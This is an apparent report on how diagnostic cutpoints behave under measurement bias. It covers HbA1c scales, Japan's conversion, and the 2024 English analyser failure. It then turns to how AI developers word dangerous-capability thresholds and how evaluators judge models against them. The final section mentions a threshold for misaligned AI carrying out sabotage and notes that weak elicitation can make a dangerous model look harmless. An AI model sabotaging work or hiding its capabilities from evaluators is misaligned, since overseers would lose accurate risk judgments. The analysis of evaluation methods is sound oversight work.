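Percentage errors also change with the scale, because the equation adds a constant, 2.15. At the cutpoint, a 3% bias in mmol/mol is 1.4 mmol/mol, which adds 0.13 percentage points to the NGSP result, a bias of 2%. A laboratory that promises to keep its bias within 3% therefore has to specify the scale.

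### Japan's 6.1%

Japan began standardizing HbA1c measurement in 1994. According to its Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare, laboratories across the country achieved good accuracy by international standards. But they used the Japan Diabetes Society (JDS) scale, on which results were about 0.4 percentage points lower than on the NGSP scale for the same blood sample.

Japan took account of this when it made HbA1c a formal criterion for diabetes in July 2010. It set the cutpoint at 6.1% on the JDS scale, and from 1 April 2012 it used 6.5% on the NGSP scale, as the Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare records. Kashiwagi, Kasuga and colleagues (2012), in *International clinical harmonization of glycated hemoglobin in Japan*, described the change for an international readership. The official formula is

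NGSP (%) = 1.02 × JDS (%) + 0.25

A JDS result of 6.1% becomes 6.47%, which rounds to 6.5%. *Hepatocellular carcinoma development in diabetic patients*, a liver cancer study, used the formula to convert HbA1c results from before the switch.

The next table shows what several values become on each scale.

| | NGSP (%) | IFCC (mmol/mol) | JDS (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the American prediabetes band | 5.7 | 39 | 5.3 |
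| DETECT-2 range for the rise in retinopathy | 6.3–6.7 | 45–50 | 5.9–6.3 |
| Diabetes cutpoint | 6.5 | 48 | 6.1 |
| Cutpoint if Japan had used 6.5% without converting it | 6.9 | 52 | 6.5 |

If Japan had used 6.5% on its JDS scale without converting it, the effective cutpoint would have been 6.88% on the NGSP scale, above the whole DETECT-2 range. HbA1c testing would have missed everyone with a JDS result from 6.1 to 6.4%, as if every laboratory in the country had read 5.5% low at the cutpoint. In the Singapore simulation by Chai and colleagues, a laboratory that read 3% low missed about a quarter of people with diabetes, so testing in Japan would probably have missed a larger share.

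Repeat testing would not have revealed this mistake. A survey that compared Japanese laboratories only with one another would have missed it too, because they would all have reported the same low number. Even when a country's laboratories agree well with one another, someone has to compare their scale with the foreign one before a cutpoint from abroad can be used there.

The 2012 switch risked the opposite mistake. A result of 6.2% on the old scale became 6.6% on the new one, which could look like a worsening. Japan's national health check-up programme was exempt from the switch at first, so the same blood could measure 6.1% at a check-up and 6.5% at a clinic.

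Japan also linked HbA1c closely to glucose testing. According to *Effects of Age and Sex in the Diagnosis of Type 2 Diabetes*, a doctor can diagnose diabetes without a repeat test if HbA1c and glucose are both high on the same occasion. Measuring both can also reveal diabetes in a patient whose HbA1c is misleadingly low.

### Agreement is not validity

Even if every laboratory agreed perfectly, reporting the same HbA1c on the same scale for the same blood, the cutpoint might still pick out the wrong people. *Validity* means how well a cutpoint identifies the people it is meant to identify.

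Variation between laboratories in HbA1c results has fallen from as high as 20% when testing began to about 3.5% (Whyte and Heald, 2025, *Could continuous subcutaneous glucose sensors (CGMS) be repurposed to diagnose diabetes*). But HbA1c and glucose tests still identify different people.

In the American national health survey, 6,890 adults with no diagnosis of diabetes had both tests between 1999 and 2006. Out of every 1,000:

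- 18 were in the diabetes range on both HbA1c and fasting glucose
- 5 were in the diabetes range on HbA1c alone
- 18 were in the diabetes range on fasting glucose alone

HbA1c and fasting glucose classified almost 98% of people the same way, but mainly because most people were below both cutpoints. Only half of those with a fasting glucose in the diabetes range also had an HbA1c in the diabetes range. Of the people in the diabetes range on at least one test, just 44% were in it on both.

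Better laboratories could reduce this disagreement only slightly, because HbA1c reflects glucose over weeks, while a fasting test measures it on one morning. Whyte and Heald point out that HbA1c can miss people whose glucose is high only intermittently or after meals.

The World Health Organization judged HbA1c and glucose about equally good at identifying people with retinopathy. Colagiuri and colleagues suggested that their data could justify lowering the glucose cutpoint from 126 to about 117 mg/dL. That would probably widen the gap between the two tests, because glucose tests would then diagnose more people whose HbA1c was below 6.5%.

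No cutpoint on either test would perfectly separate people with retinopathy from those without it. In the study of 3,124 Chinese adults, 15% of those with retinopathy had normal glucose.

### Should the cutpoint differ between ethnic groups?

Black Americans have a higher average HbA1c than white Americans, by about 0.4 percentage points according to Whyte and Heald. If this difference exists at the same glucose level, a single cutpoint will diagnose some Black patients whose glucose is below the diabetes range. In the American survey, people in the diabetes range on HbA1c alone were more likely to be Black than those in it on glucose alone, which is consistent with that concern.

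Some retinopathy data also suggest that Black patients might need a higher cutpoint than white patients. The American Academy of Ophthalmology describes a University of Miami analysis of 5,338 participants in the national survey of 2005 to 2008. The HbA1c level that predicted retinopathy was 6.0% in white participants, 6.4% in Hispanic participants and 6.5% in Black participants. However, the Academy describes all the participants as having diabetes, and thresholds from people already diagnosed may not suit people being tested for the first time.

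Butler and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion. In their pooled data, retinopathy was much more common in Black Americans at every HbA1c level.

| HbA1c | Retinopathy in Black Americans | Retinopathy in everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Below 6.0% | 11.1% | 2.8% |
| 6.0–6.4% | 11.9% | 1.9% |
| 6.5% or more | 23.9% | 6.7% |

They suggested that a lower cutpoint might suit Black Americans, and also people over 55, who had about three times the odds of retinopathy. But the figures for Black Americans come from only about 2,500 people, and one of the studies covered only older people who were overweight or obese. The table also gives only weak support for a lower cutpoint, because retinopathy was about as common below 6.0% as from 6.0 to 6.4%, and doubled only at 6.5% or more. The high rate at low HbA1c may have causes other than glucose, such as high blood pressure, which a lower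 diabetes cutpoint would not address.

A third study, which Butler and colleagues included in their review, used the same survey years as the Miami researchers and reported no ethnic difference in how HbA1c relates to retinopathy. These contradictory results give little support for separate ethnic cutpoints, whether higher or lower.

A correction based on race would also be wrong for many individuals. Some Black patients carry the genetic variant that makes HbA1c read too low, and raising the cutpoint for all Black patients would make diabetes even harder to detect in those carriers. The World Health Organization called for long-term studies in all major ethnic groups, which could show who develops complications in a way that further laboratory standardization cannot.

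### Could continuous glucose monitoring settle uncertain cases?

A continuous glucose monitor is a wearable sensor that measures glucose under the skin, day and night. Whyte and Heald argue that doctors could use it when a patient's HbA1c is borderline or misleading. A patient on dialysis, for example, may have a falsely low HbA1c because the treatment changes how long red blood cells last. A monitor's readings do not depend on red blood cells, and they include the peaks after meals that HbA1c, as an average, can hide.

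Whyte and Heald base their case on how much time people spend at different glucose levels. People without diabetes have glucose between 3.9 and 7.8 mmol/L (70 to 140 mg/dL) for about 89 to 99% of the day. In people with early signs of type 1 diabetes, spending at least 18% of the time above 7.8 mmol/L was associated with an 80% risk of developing the full disease within a year. For type 2 diabetes, they cite a study of 100 mostly Mexican American participants, in which those with diabetes spent more time between 7.8 and 10.0 mmol/L than those at risk of it.

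Monitors could be especially useful after a pregnancy with gestational diabetes, when HbA1c and glucose tolerance results often disagree. Doctors recommend a repeat tolerance test, but only about a quarter of women attend, largely because it is inconvenient. Trials of monitors for these women are under way.

These findings show that monitors can distinguish groups of people, which is easier than deciding whether one person with an HbA1c of 6.4% has diabetes. To make that decision, doctors would need a cutpoint for the monitor, and Whyte and Heald acknowledge that none exists. They also note that sensors are less accurate than laboratory glucose tests at any one moment, and that wearing one may temporarily change how a person eats. Cost and availability are also obstacles in many countries.

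A monitor would be most useful as a second test, because it doesn't share the laboratory's HbA1c bias. Using it to define diabetes would mean repeating much of the work behind HbA1c. Researchers would have to establish how much time at high glucose leads to retinopathy, and manufacturers would have to make different sensors give nearly the same reading for the same person.

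## What does remaining bias do to patients near 6.5% today?

Laboratories' HbA1c results agree more closely than they did when committees adopted the 6.5% cutpoint, but the choice of analyser can still decide whether a patient near the cutpoint gets a result in the diabetes range. An American survey published in August 2026 measured these everyday differences. England had a more serious failure in 2024, when one model of analyser read too high and at least 55,000 people needed new tests.

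### Everyday differences in the 2026 survey

Three times a year, CAP sends five blood samples to laboratories and compares their results with reference values from eight NGSP-certified methods. About 2,500 laboratories took part in the second survey of 2026, according to *College of American Pathologists (CAP) GH5 Survey Data* (Rohlfing, 2026). The coefficient of variation (CV) across all laboratories and methods was 2.5 to 2.7%, compared with 3.5 to 4.2% in 2010. Most of that improvement came before 2022, when the CV was already 2.2 to 2.8%.

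One sample had a reference value of 6.34%, which is in the prediabetes range. The table lists the average result for seven of the 25 methods. The last column estimates how many of each method's users would report 6.5% or more, by applying the misclassification formula to the method's average and CV.

| Method | Laboratories | Average result | CV | Share reporting 6.5% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
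| Tosoh G8 | 205 | 6.55% | 1.7% | 67% |
| Beckman AU HbA1c Advanced | 112 | 6.46% | 2.5% | 40% |
| Roche cobas c500 series | 536 | 6.36% | 2.1% | 15% |
| Abbott Alinity | 310 | 6.35% | 1.4% | 5% |
| Trinity Biotech Premier Hb9210 | 46 | 6.31% | 2.2% | 9% |
| Siemens Atellica CH | 179 | 6.24% | 1.5% | under 1% |
| Vitros | 190 | 6.17% | 2.3% | 1% |

A patient with this blood would get a diabetes result from two-thirds of the Tosoh G8 laboratories but from 1% of the Vitros laboratories. If results are rounded to one decimal place, the shares are 82% and 2%. On all five samples, the Tosoh G8 average was too high and the Vitros average was too low, so the gap is unlikely to be chance.

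The two groups in effect use different cutpoints. The average Tosoh G8 laboratory would report 6.5% for a patient whose reference value was about 6.29%, while the average Vitros laboratory would report 6.5% for a patient whose reference value was about 6.68%. Those values are roughly the two ends of the DETECT-2 range for retinopathy, and which one applies to a patient depends on the local laboratory's analyser.

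Across all 25 methods, about 350 of the 2,485 laboratories (14%) would report 6.5% or more for this sample. About 140 of those 350 use the Tosoh G8, although only 8% of all the laboratories do. In 2010, about 29% of laboratories would have placed a sample with a reference value of 6.3% in the diabetes range, so the risk of a false diabetes result at this level has roughly halved.

The disagreement is just as large at the start of the prediabetes range. For a sample at 5.79%, slightly above the American limit of 5.7%, about 98% of Tosoh G8 laboratories would report prediabetes, compared with 27% of Vitros laboratories.

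The Tosoh G8 is also one of the more precise methods, among the 15 listed in Rohlfing whose laboratories met the recommended CV of 2.5% or less on every sample. A repeat test at another Tosoh G8 laboratory would therefore probably give the same error. The guideline that recommends this CV limit also recommends "ideally no measurable bias", which the Tosoh G8 did not achieve.

These figures come from a single round of samples. A method's bias can change when the manufacturer supplies a new batch of reagent or calibrator (the material of known HbA1c used to set an analyser's scale). Rohlfing points out that manufacturers earn NGSP certification at their own site, under optimal conditions, with one instrument and one batch each of reagent and calibrator. Laboratories in the survey often use several batches, and sometimes different instruments, so a certified method can perform worse in practice.

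### Two limits for an acceptable result

Both averages were well within CAP's limit of ±6%, which for a sample at 6.34% allows results from 5.96% to 6.72%. On this sample, 98.8% of laboratories passed, even though about 14% would have put the patient in the wrong category.

Since January 2025, federal rules have required all American HbA1c surveys to use a limit of ±8%, according to NGSP (2026). CAP still requires the laboratories it accredits to meet ±6% and document what they did about any result outside that range. A laboratory that reads 7% too high can therefore meet the federal limit but fail CAP's. It would report diabetes-range results for patients with reference values of about 6.1% or higher.

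The next table compares how well the two limits detect bias. It shows the chance that a laboratory passes on all five samples in a survey if its CV is 1.5%, the recommended maximum for scatter within one laboratory.

| Laboratory's bias | All five results within ±6% | All five results within ±8% |
|---|---|---|
| None | over 99% | over 99% |
| 3% high | 88% | over 99% |
| 5% high | 22% | 87% |
| 7% high | under 1% | 21% |

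CAP's limit usually detects a 5% bias, but the federal limit usually doesn't. Both usually miss a 3% bias, although a bias of that size misclassifies many patients near the cutpoint.

In Westgard QC's *PFLM Response to HbA1c bias review* (2026), the Patient Focussed Laboratory Medicine Group, British specialists who came together after the English failure, makes a reasonable argument against overly strict limits. Laboratories lose confidence in a limit that few methods can meet, but if the limit is too wide, a laboratory can comply while giving clinically unacceptable results. A strict limit also fails some unbiased laboratories because of scatter. With a CV of 2.5%, an unbiased laboratory would have at least one result outside ±6% in about 8% of surveys, compared with less than 1% for ±8%.

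This objection is weak against the ±6% limit in 2026, because 96.8 to 98.8% of laboratories met that limit on each sample. Most laboratories that would pass at ±8% but fail at ±6% have a bias worth correcting. Both limits are still too wide to give a patient at 6.34% a consistent diagnosis.

### How an English analyser came to read high

English laboratories report HbA1c in mmol/mol, and the diabetes cutpoint is 48. Results from 42 to 47, or about 6.0 to 6.4% on the NGSP scale, count as "non-diabetic hyperglycaemia", the English term for prediabetes. Some hospital laboratories measured HbA1c with the Premier Hb9210, which Trinity Biotech makes and Menarini distributes in Britain. It measures all glycated haemoglobin and calculates HbA1c from that, while its main competitor, made by Tosoh, measures HbA1c directly.

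Britain's medical device regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), received the first report of high readings in April 2024, according to its *Trinity Biotech Premier Hb9210™ HbA1c Analyser* (2025). Reports came from hospitals and the organisers of proficiency surveys. In some cases two analysers gave different results, and in others survey results were too high or a patient's results over time looked wrong.

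The problem became public in September 2024, when the trust that runs Luton and Dunstable Hospital announced that 11,000 patients needed retesting. Trinity Biotech then sent its customers three safety notices in less than a month, which Freeman (2026), in *Mass Diabetes Diagnoses in the UK*, describes:

- On 30 September, the company said it had received eight complaints and was investigating calibrators and carryover, in which traces of one blood sample contaminate the next. It told laboratories to run control samples at the start and end of each run and after every 50 samples.
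- On 7 October, it said it was dealing with carryover through maintenance and training. It had retested its calibrator batches, and all of them had passed.
- On 25 October, it named a combination of causes and promised tighter statistical control over how it assigned values to calibrators and control samples.

The company issued a new calibrator in November. But when the MHRA published its own notice on 22 July 2025, 15 months after the first report, it warned that some laboratories might still have the bias. It told doctors to consider recalling patients diagnosed since April 2024.

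A laboratory's results can shift even when every calibrator batch passes inspection. In Trinity Biotech's account of the calibrator problem, every batch had met the company's specification, but the assigned values of earlier batches had tended towards the lower limit and those of recent batches towards the upper one. If the specification allowed an error of 2% either way, a laboratory could change from a batch 2% too low to one 2% too high, and all its patients' results would rise by about 4%.

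The other two causes were in the laboratories. A part called the probe needle guide contributed to carryover, and the company told laboratories to remove it. The analysers also needed maintenance every six months or 15,000 samples, whichever came first, and some laboratories had not followed this schedule. The company thought laboratories were more likely to notice the calibrator shift if their analyser was in poor condition.

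Hospitals and the manufacturer disagreed about who was responsible. In late 2024 the company told the health-service magazine HSJ that its system "continues to operate within specification when operated per manufacturer's instructions". South Tees Hospitals NHS Foundation Trust blamed a problem with the manufacturer's supply of calibrator material. A rapid review by NHS England, which oversees the health service in England, concluded that the method was at fault.

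The dates fit a shared cause such as the calibrator better than separate maintenance failures. South Tees reports inaccurate results from 1 July to 22 November 2024, and County Durham and Darlington NHS Foundation Trust's *Important information HbA1c blood test accuracy* gives the same dates for that trust. Chesterfield Royal Hospital (2025) gives 25 June to 2 December. Laboratories in different parts of the country are unlikely to have neglected their analysers at the same time, and all these periods ended around the time the new calibrator arrived.

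Local conditions probably mattered too. Maidstone reported a problem only in July, while Barking, Havering and Redbridge hospitals in east London had two affected periods. The first ran from January to March 2024, before anyone had reported the bias to the MHRA, and the second from August until January 2025. A calibrator change in the summer cannot explain both periods.

### Why testing continued

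Laboratories and survey organisers had noticed the bias by the spring of 2024. Freeman reports that it appeared as an "intermittent issue" in surveys and laboratories' own quality control by mid-April and again by mid-July. Testing continued partly because nobody was clearly responsible for stopping it once a laboratory had reported the problem to the manufacturer.

The way some laboratories judged their survey results also hid the bias. The Patient Focussed group found that they compared their results with the average for other users of the same analyser rather than with the international reference value. CAP had dropped that kind of comparison from its American HbA1c surveys years earlier.

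Laboratories also measure control samples of known HbA1c every day, but Freeman lists a lack of independent control material among the likely contributing factors. Trinity Biotech assigned the values of both its controls and its calibrators. When one company assigns both, the same error can affect both, so the control may look normal while patients' results are too high.

According to the group, tracking the average of patients' results would have revealed the bias months earlier, but very few laboratories did this. A rough calculation supports the claim. In the Singapore survey, the standard deviation of HbA1c was about 12% of the average, so the average of 1,000 results would have a standard error of about 0.4%. Hospital patients vary more, because many already have diabetes, but even if that doubled the standard error to 0.8%, a 3% rise would stand out. An analyser that runs 15,000 samples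 in six months collects 1,000 results in about 12 days.

The second test that confirms a diagnosis gave little protection, because British guidance told doctors to use the same laboratory for it.

Some early investigations were wrongly reassuring. HSJ reported in late 2024 that at least four hospital laboratories had investigated the problem and decided they didn't need to retest anyone. One was in Norwich, where the trust said there had been no clinically significant changes. The trust later said that about 200 patients needed retesting, according to Healthcare Management's *NHSE reveals 18 trusts with flawed diabetes tests*.

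Doctors and patients could not easily find out which laboratories had the problem. NHS England declined for a year to name all the trusts involved, so HSJ (2025) worked out a list of 16 from accreditation records. NHS England later named 18.

The IBMS, the professional body for biomedical scientists, took a more favourable view of the laboratories. Its *Scientists lead response to HbA1c errors* (2025) credits "swift action by laboratory teams" with identifying the faults and describes rigorous quality protocols as the main safeguard. Clinicians in the Luton laboratory did help to raise the alarm, and their laboratory asked NHS England to investigate in early 2025. But five months passed between the first report to the regulator and the Luton recall, and other hospitals continued to issue inaccurate results for at least two months after the recall.

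Britain also had no national system for deciding what to do about these scattered warnings. Marrington, Sinclair and MacKenzie explain in *The missing piece* (2026) that survey organisers have had to fund themselves and compete for customers since 1990, and that no single body assesses the performance of British laboratories. Laboratories must take part in surveys to be accredited, but the quality of the surveys varies. Most of the problems the paper describes with other blood tests also came from manufacturers. Very few laboratories reported faulty tests through the MHRA's official scheme, which left the regulator short of evidence.

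### How many diagnoses were wrong

The best-known figure, 55,000, is the number of people who needed retesting. BBC's *Error leaves 55,000 diabetes patients needing new tests*, the investigation that made it public, says only some of them had a wrong diagnosis. Other accounts, including the introduction to Freeman's article, treat all of them as misdiagnosed. The article itself estimates 50,000 to 55,000 wrong diagnoses of diabetes or prediabetes.

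The retests at Luton show why that is too high. About three-quarters of the 11,000 people invited had a new test. In 45% of cases the new result differed from the old one by more than the method's tolerance. For 21% of patients the diagnosis changed from diabetes to prediabetes, and for another 21% from prediabetes to normal. If those percentages refer to everyone retested, about 1,700 people lost a diabetes diagnosis, a similar number lost a prediabetes diagnosis, and more than half kept their category.

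Bias did not cause all of those changes. People newly diagnosed with diabetes may lose weight or start medication, and both can lower HbA1c before the retest. Random error also matters, because the hospital retested people whose first result was high. In the Singapore simulation, about one in six single results in the diabetes range would be false even in a precise laboratory with no bias, and a second test would correct many of them.

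NHS England also estimated the effect by counting diagnoses. Doctors diagnosed about 10,000 (4%) more people with type 2 diabetes in 2024 than expected. If 21% of the 55,000 people had lost a diabetes diagnosis, as at Luton, the total would be about 11,500. The two estimates are close, but partly by luck, because Luton may have had an unusually severe problem and other trusts chose patients for retesting by different rules.

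The 4% increase also implies a large effect in the affected areas. About 250,000 diagnoses were expected nationally, if 10,000 extra cases were a 4% increase. NHS England said the problem affected fewer than 10% of its laboratories. If those laboratories normally accounted for a tenth of diagnoses, and the bias caused all the extra cases, their diagnoses rose by about 40% over the year. A bias of 2.5% would increase diabetes results in the Singapore population by about the same proportion. But most of the affected English laboratories had the problem for only part of the year, so either their bias was larger than 2.5% or something else added to the national total.

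Freeman describes an analysis of patient records that found an unexpected rise in diabetes and prediabetes diagnoses around July and August 2024. The rise occurred in areas whose laboratories used the Trinity Biotech analyser, but not in areas that used Tosoh's. A national increase in testing would have raised diagnoses in both.

The National Diabetes Audit, which collects diabetes records from English general practices, has since made this comparison more systematically. NHS England's *National Diabetes Audit (NDA) HbA1c Analyser Issue Detailed Analysis File* (2026) covers new diagnoses of type 2 diabetes and prediabetes from January 2024 to March 2025. It compares each month with the same month a year earlier, separately for practices that used an affected laboratory and for a control group. The extra growth in the affected practices estimates false diagnoses better than the national total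 of 10,000 does, because the control group shows how much diagnoses would have grown anyway.

Even that comparison cannot identify which patients had a wrong diagnosis. It includes the early cases in east London because it starts in January 2024, when the bias had already appeared there. However, it relies on assigning each practice to the correct laboratory. Some patients diagnosed prematurely in 2024 may have developed diabetes since, and would no longer count as wrongly labelled.

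### Sorting out individual patients

Hospitals could not correct old results by subtracting the bias from each one, because it had varied over time. *Standard Operational Procedure (SOP) for Primary Care for managing patients* (Akinlade, 2025) sets out how the east London trust dealt with this. The trust could identify the affected periods but could not determine what any one patient's result should have been.

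The trust first invited newly diagnosed patients with results from 48 to 55 mmol/mol for a retest, since their category was most likely to change. The upper limit was generous, because the analyser would have had to read about 10% too high on the NGSP scale to give someone just below the cutpoint a result of 55. Patients with higher results almost certainly had diabetes.

A retest of 48 or more confirmed the diagnosis. If the result was lower, the doctor could review the patient's history, other medicines and changes in lifestyle before deciding whether to remove the diagnosis. Akinlade warns that removing it by mistake carries a high risk of harm, because a patient with diabetes could then miss treatment and eye screening.

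In August 2025 the trust was still using the Premier Hb9210 and expected to replace it in September or October. Until then, BHRUT (2025) told doctors not to diagnose diabetes from the analyser's HbA1c results alone. They could use fasting glucose or wait for the new analyser. Doctors could still use HbA1c to monitor people already diagnosed, since a steady bias does less harm in monitoring.

Britain had already accepted HbA1c for diagnosis, but the manufacturer, Trinity Biotech, had listed the analyser's purpose only as monitoring people with diabetes. Reflecting that purpose, the first safety notice said serious harm was unlikely because HbA1c "is not the only test used for glucose monitoring". That was fair for patients whose doctors also check their glucose, but someone without symptoms could be diagnosed from HbA1c results alone. After the failure, Trinity Biotech agreed to add diagnosis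 to the analyser's stated purpose.

### Was the harm small?

NHS England's national clinical director for diabetes, Clare Hambling, acknowledged that a possible misdiagnosis was worrying but said that "the clinical risk of harm to patients following this issue is low". NHS England reasoned that doctors would normally offer lifestyle advice and support programmes before prescribing drugs. Early evidence from hospitals was consistent with this. In late 2024, a freedom of information request showed that the Luton trust had found fewer than five cases of harm, all of which it considered low, though its reviews were unfinished. The east London trust said in August 2025 that no patients had complained.

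These assessments can leave out experiences like that of Vicky Davies, a 36-year-old from Hull whose case the BBC reported. She was told in October 2024 that she had type 2 diabetes. She tried to lose weight, went for eye screening and later took metformin, a drug that lowers blood glucose, at the maximum dose for four months. She had stomach problems and dizziness, and took time off work for appointments. When a new test in April 2025 showed no diabetes, she assumed the drug had worked. She learned later that month that the original result might have been wrong.

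Her mistake was natural, and other patients may have made it too. A lower result after treatment looks the same whether the drug worked or the laboratory corrected its calibration. Patients whose results improved for no obvious reason would have had little cause to complain, so a lack of complaints is weak evidence that few were harmed.

A diagnosis can also affect people who never take medication. Freeman mentions higher insurance premiums and, in some cases, restrictions on driving. In Pulse's *GPs with patients impacted by faulty diabetes tests to come forward*, Kamila Hawthorne, chair of the professional body for British general practitioners, raised patients' distress and the extra work for doctors. Freeman notes that investigators had no clear definition of "patient harm", so a small count of harmful cases is hard to interpret.

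The main physical danger was probably to people who already had diabetes. If a doctor increased their treatment because of a falsely high result, their glucose could fall too low. The MHRA advised patients to seek medical help immediately if they became shaky or confused or lost consciousness after a change in medication. The retesting figures provide little information about this group because several hospitals concentrated on new diagnoses.

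"Low clinical risk" therefore fairly describes the physical danger to most newly diagnosed patients, but it summarizes the whole failure poorly, because thousands of people wrongly believed they had a lifelong disease and tens of thousands more had to find out whether they did.

### Changes since 2024

By late 2026 the original fault seemed to be largely under control. NHS England said that every affected laboratory had either replaced its analysers or introduced its own quality checks, and that diagnoses in those areas had returned to normal levels. Trinity Biotech told the BBC that it had worked closely with the regulator and warned all its British customers in 2024. In the American survey of August 2026, the Premier Hb9210 averaged 6.31% on the sample at 6.34%, and was slightly low on all five samples. This is good evidence of how the analyser now performs in American laboratories, but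 a British laboratory could still have a local problem.

The analyser problem affected the official statistics, and NHS England's *National Diabetes Audit (NDA) 2025-26 quarterly report for England* still warns readers about it. A researcher who saw new cases rise in 2024 and then fall could easily mistake a calibration error for a change in the nation's health.

Fixing the oversight of laboratories will take longer. Marrington, Freedman and colleagues (2026) note in *Clinical quality in UK laboratory medicine* that an earlier inquiry, the Barnes report, examined how variation between tests led to misdiagnosis, but few of its recommendations were put into practice. This time, NHS England has set up a committee on diagnostic quality and safety, and the MHRA has agreed to form a team to monitor laboratory tests already on the market.

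Two British survey organisers have also adopted a limit of 5% for total error in HbA1c. If they apply it in mmol/mol, the unit British laboratories use, it is equivalent to only about 3.3% on the NGSP scale at the cutpoint, little more than half of CAP's limit. The average Tosoh G8 result in the American survey, 6.55% for a sample at 6.34%, would then be almost exactly at the British limit.

Under a stricter limit, fewer patients are mislabelled, but some still fall on the wrong side of the cutpoints in national guidance, which the Patient Focussed group calls "magic numbers". The group has therefore asked the Association for Laboratory Medicine, a British professional body, to propose a way of diagnosing diabetes and prediabetes that takes measurement uncertainty into account. One option is to require a glucose test whenever HbA1c is only just above the cutpoint, as Saudek and colleagues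 proposed in 2008. The patient at 6.34% whose laboratory reported 6.55% would then have a glucose test before any diagnosis.

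## How are dangerous-capability thresholds written, and do evaluators' scores agree?

Developers write most dangerous-capability thresholds in words, so somebody has to judge whether test results show that a model has crossed one. The results can also differ between evaluators who test the same model. One evaluator may allow more attempts or better tools than another, test a version with different safeguards, or grade the answers by a different rule. In one study, a small change to a scoring rule raised the measured rate of bad answers from 27% to 42%.

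A *dangerous-capability threshold* is a level of AI ability at which a developer or a rule requires stronger safeguards or a halt. An *evaluator* is the developer, government institute or independent group that tests a model and reports a score. *Elicitation* means the prompts, tools, attempts and computing budget an evaluator uses to draw out the model's best performance, so poor elicitation can make a dangerous model look harmless.

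### How developers word the thresholds

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, sets out its thresholds in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. Anthropic still listed this version as current on 2 December 2026. The policy contains four thresholds, including two for weapons, which Anthropic calls CB-1 and CB-2.

| Threshold | What a model would have to be able to do | Numbers in the definition |
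|---|---|---|
| Non-novel chemical or biological weapons (CB-1) | "Significantly help" people with a basic technical background to make and use a weapon that could cause catastrophic damage | None |
| Novel chemical or biological weapons (CB-2) | "Functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that limits the development of new weapons | Rough descriptions only |
| Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | Plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely | None |
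| Automated research | Fully automate, or dramatically speed up, the work of large, top-tier research teams | Cost within a factor of 5, or double the rate of progress |

The footnotes to CB-2 describe a team with millions of dollars and help from recent PhDs, using the model in place of one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. The weapon would have to be able to cause harm on the scale of COVID-19 or worse. These details narrow the meaning, but none of the numbers is a test score, so an evaluator still has to decide how good a model's advice must be before it "substitutes" for a specialist.

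The threshold for automated research comes closest to a cutpoint. A model could meet it by replacing all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. Anthropic would also consider it met if AI doubled the rate of progress in AI capabilities. Progress multiplies from year to year, so doubling the rate means fitting two years' growth into one. If computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each improve threefold in a normal year, the combined gain is ninefold, and double the rate would give

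9 × 9 = 81-fold

Researchers could become twice as productive without reaching this level, because doubling the inputs to research doesn't necessarily double its pace. The February 2026 version could be read either way, and Anthropic clarified it in April after readers pointed out the ambiguity.

Applying this threshold takes a good deal of judgment, even though it includes a number. Anthropic has to compare its current rate of progress with the rate it would expect without much help from AI, and with the fastest rate it observed over at least three generations of models before AI contributed much. It must also be plausible that automation, rather than more staff or computing power, caused a substantial part of the doubling. No single test can measure how fast the company would have progressed without its own models.

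Other large developers have written thresholds in a similar way. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025 version) and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025 version) mostly describe what a model would enable people to do. OpenAI's version also includes a numerical criterion for research speed, met when a new generation of model is produced in a fifth of the time it took in 2024.

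Anthropic acknowledges that it can't yet specify in detail which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a threshold. Its framework therefore calls for developers to make a strong argument that their models are safe, without specifying which tests to use. Anthropic accepts that this is a problem, because one organisation's view of a good risk assessment "may be very different from another's".

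The response to crossing a threshold is also less fixed than it used to be. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that in its original 2023 policy, Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level. The current version separates the company's own plans from recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following alone. Its plans for automated research include logging all critical development work and publishing risk reports that at least one outside expert reviews.

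Changes in wording make it harder to compare verdicts over time. Anthropic split its threshold for AI research into two levels in March 2025, rewrote the whole policy in February 2026, and revised the definition of CB-2 in May 2026. A model that fell short of CB-2 in April and one that fell short in June were therefore judged against different definitions.

### From test results to a verdict

Anthropic's decision about Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026 shows how test results inform a verdict. Anthropic releases its most capable model in two forms, a Fable version for general use and a Mythos version with looser safeguards for vetted users. With each release it publishes a *system card*, which describes the tests it ran. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the card's passages on CB-2 in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

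Participants used the model to work on two research scenarios, one about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and one about rare-earth elements. Graders then rated the reports they produced. The main results were:

- No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.
- Graders estimated that it would take 15 working days to reproduce the reports without the model. For Claude Opus 5.5, released seven weeks earlier, the figure was 8.4 days.
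- Of the 32 participants, 27 said they could not have completed the task in 16 hours without the model.
- The model made "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment", such as citing research of little relevance and overestimating how new its ideas were.

Anthropic concluded that the model had not reached CB-2, though the measures were mixed. The graders estimated that the work saved had risen by nearly 80% in one generation. Fifteen eight-hour working days is 120 hours, more than seven times the 16 hours in the participants' question. But the resulting plans were still not very feasible, and producing an unworkable plan quickly does not replace a world-leading specialist.

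That is a sensible reading of the evidence, and Mowshowitz agreed with the verdict. He also asked what higher number would have triggered the threshold, and complained that such decisions ultimately depend on "vibes". If a different group of graders had given the best report 6 out of 10, the policy would have had no rule for deciding whether that was enough.

Elicitation also affected the results. Teams reported significant operational problems, caused at least partly by the product and its tools rather than the model's ability. An evaluator with better tools might have obtained more feasible reports from the same model.

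Anthropic reached the same verdict on CB-2 for four other models between June and September, with varying confidence. According to *claude fable 5*, a copy of the June system card, the decision on Mythos 5 was "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. In July, Anthropic judged that Opus 5 posed no greater chemical or biological risk than Mythos 5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 reports that the model fell short of the threshold "with some uncertainty". Opus 5.5 followed three weeks later. According to its *System Card* (2026), it differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and still had several of the weaknesses that had kept that model below the threshold.

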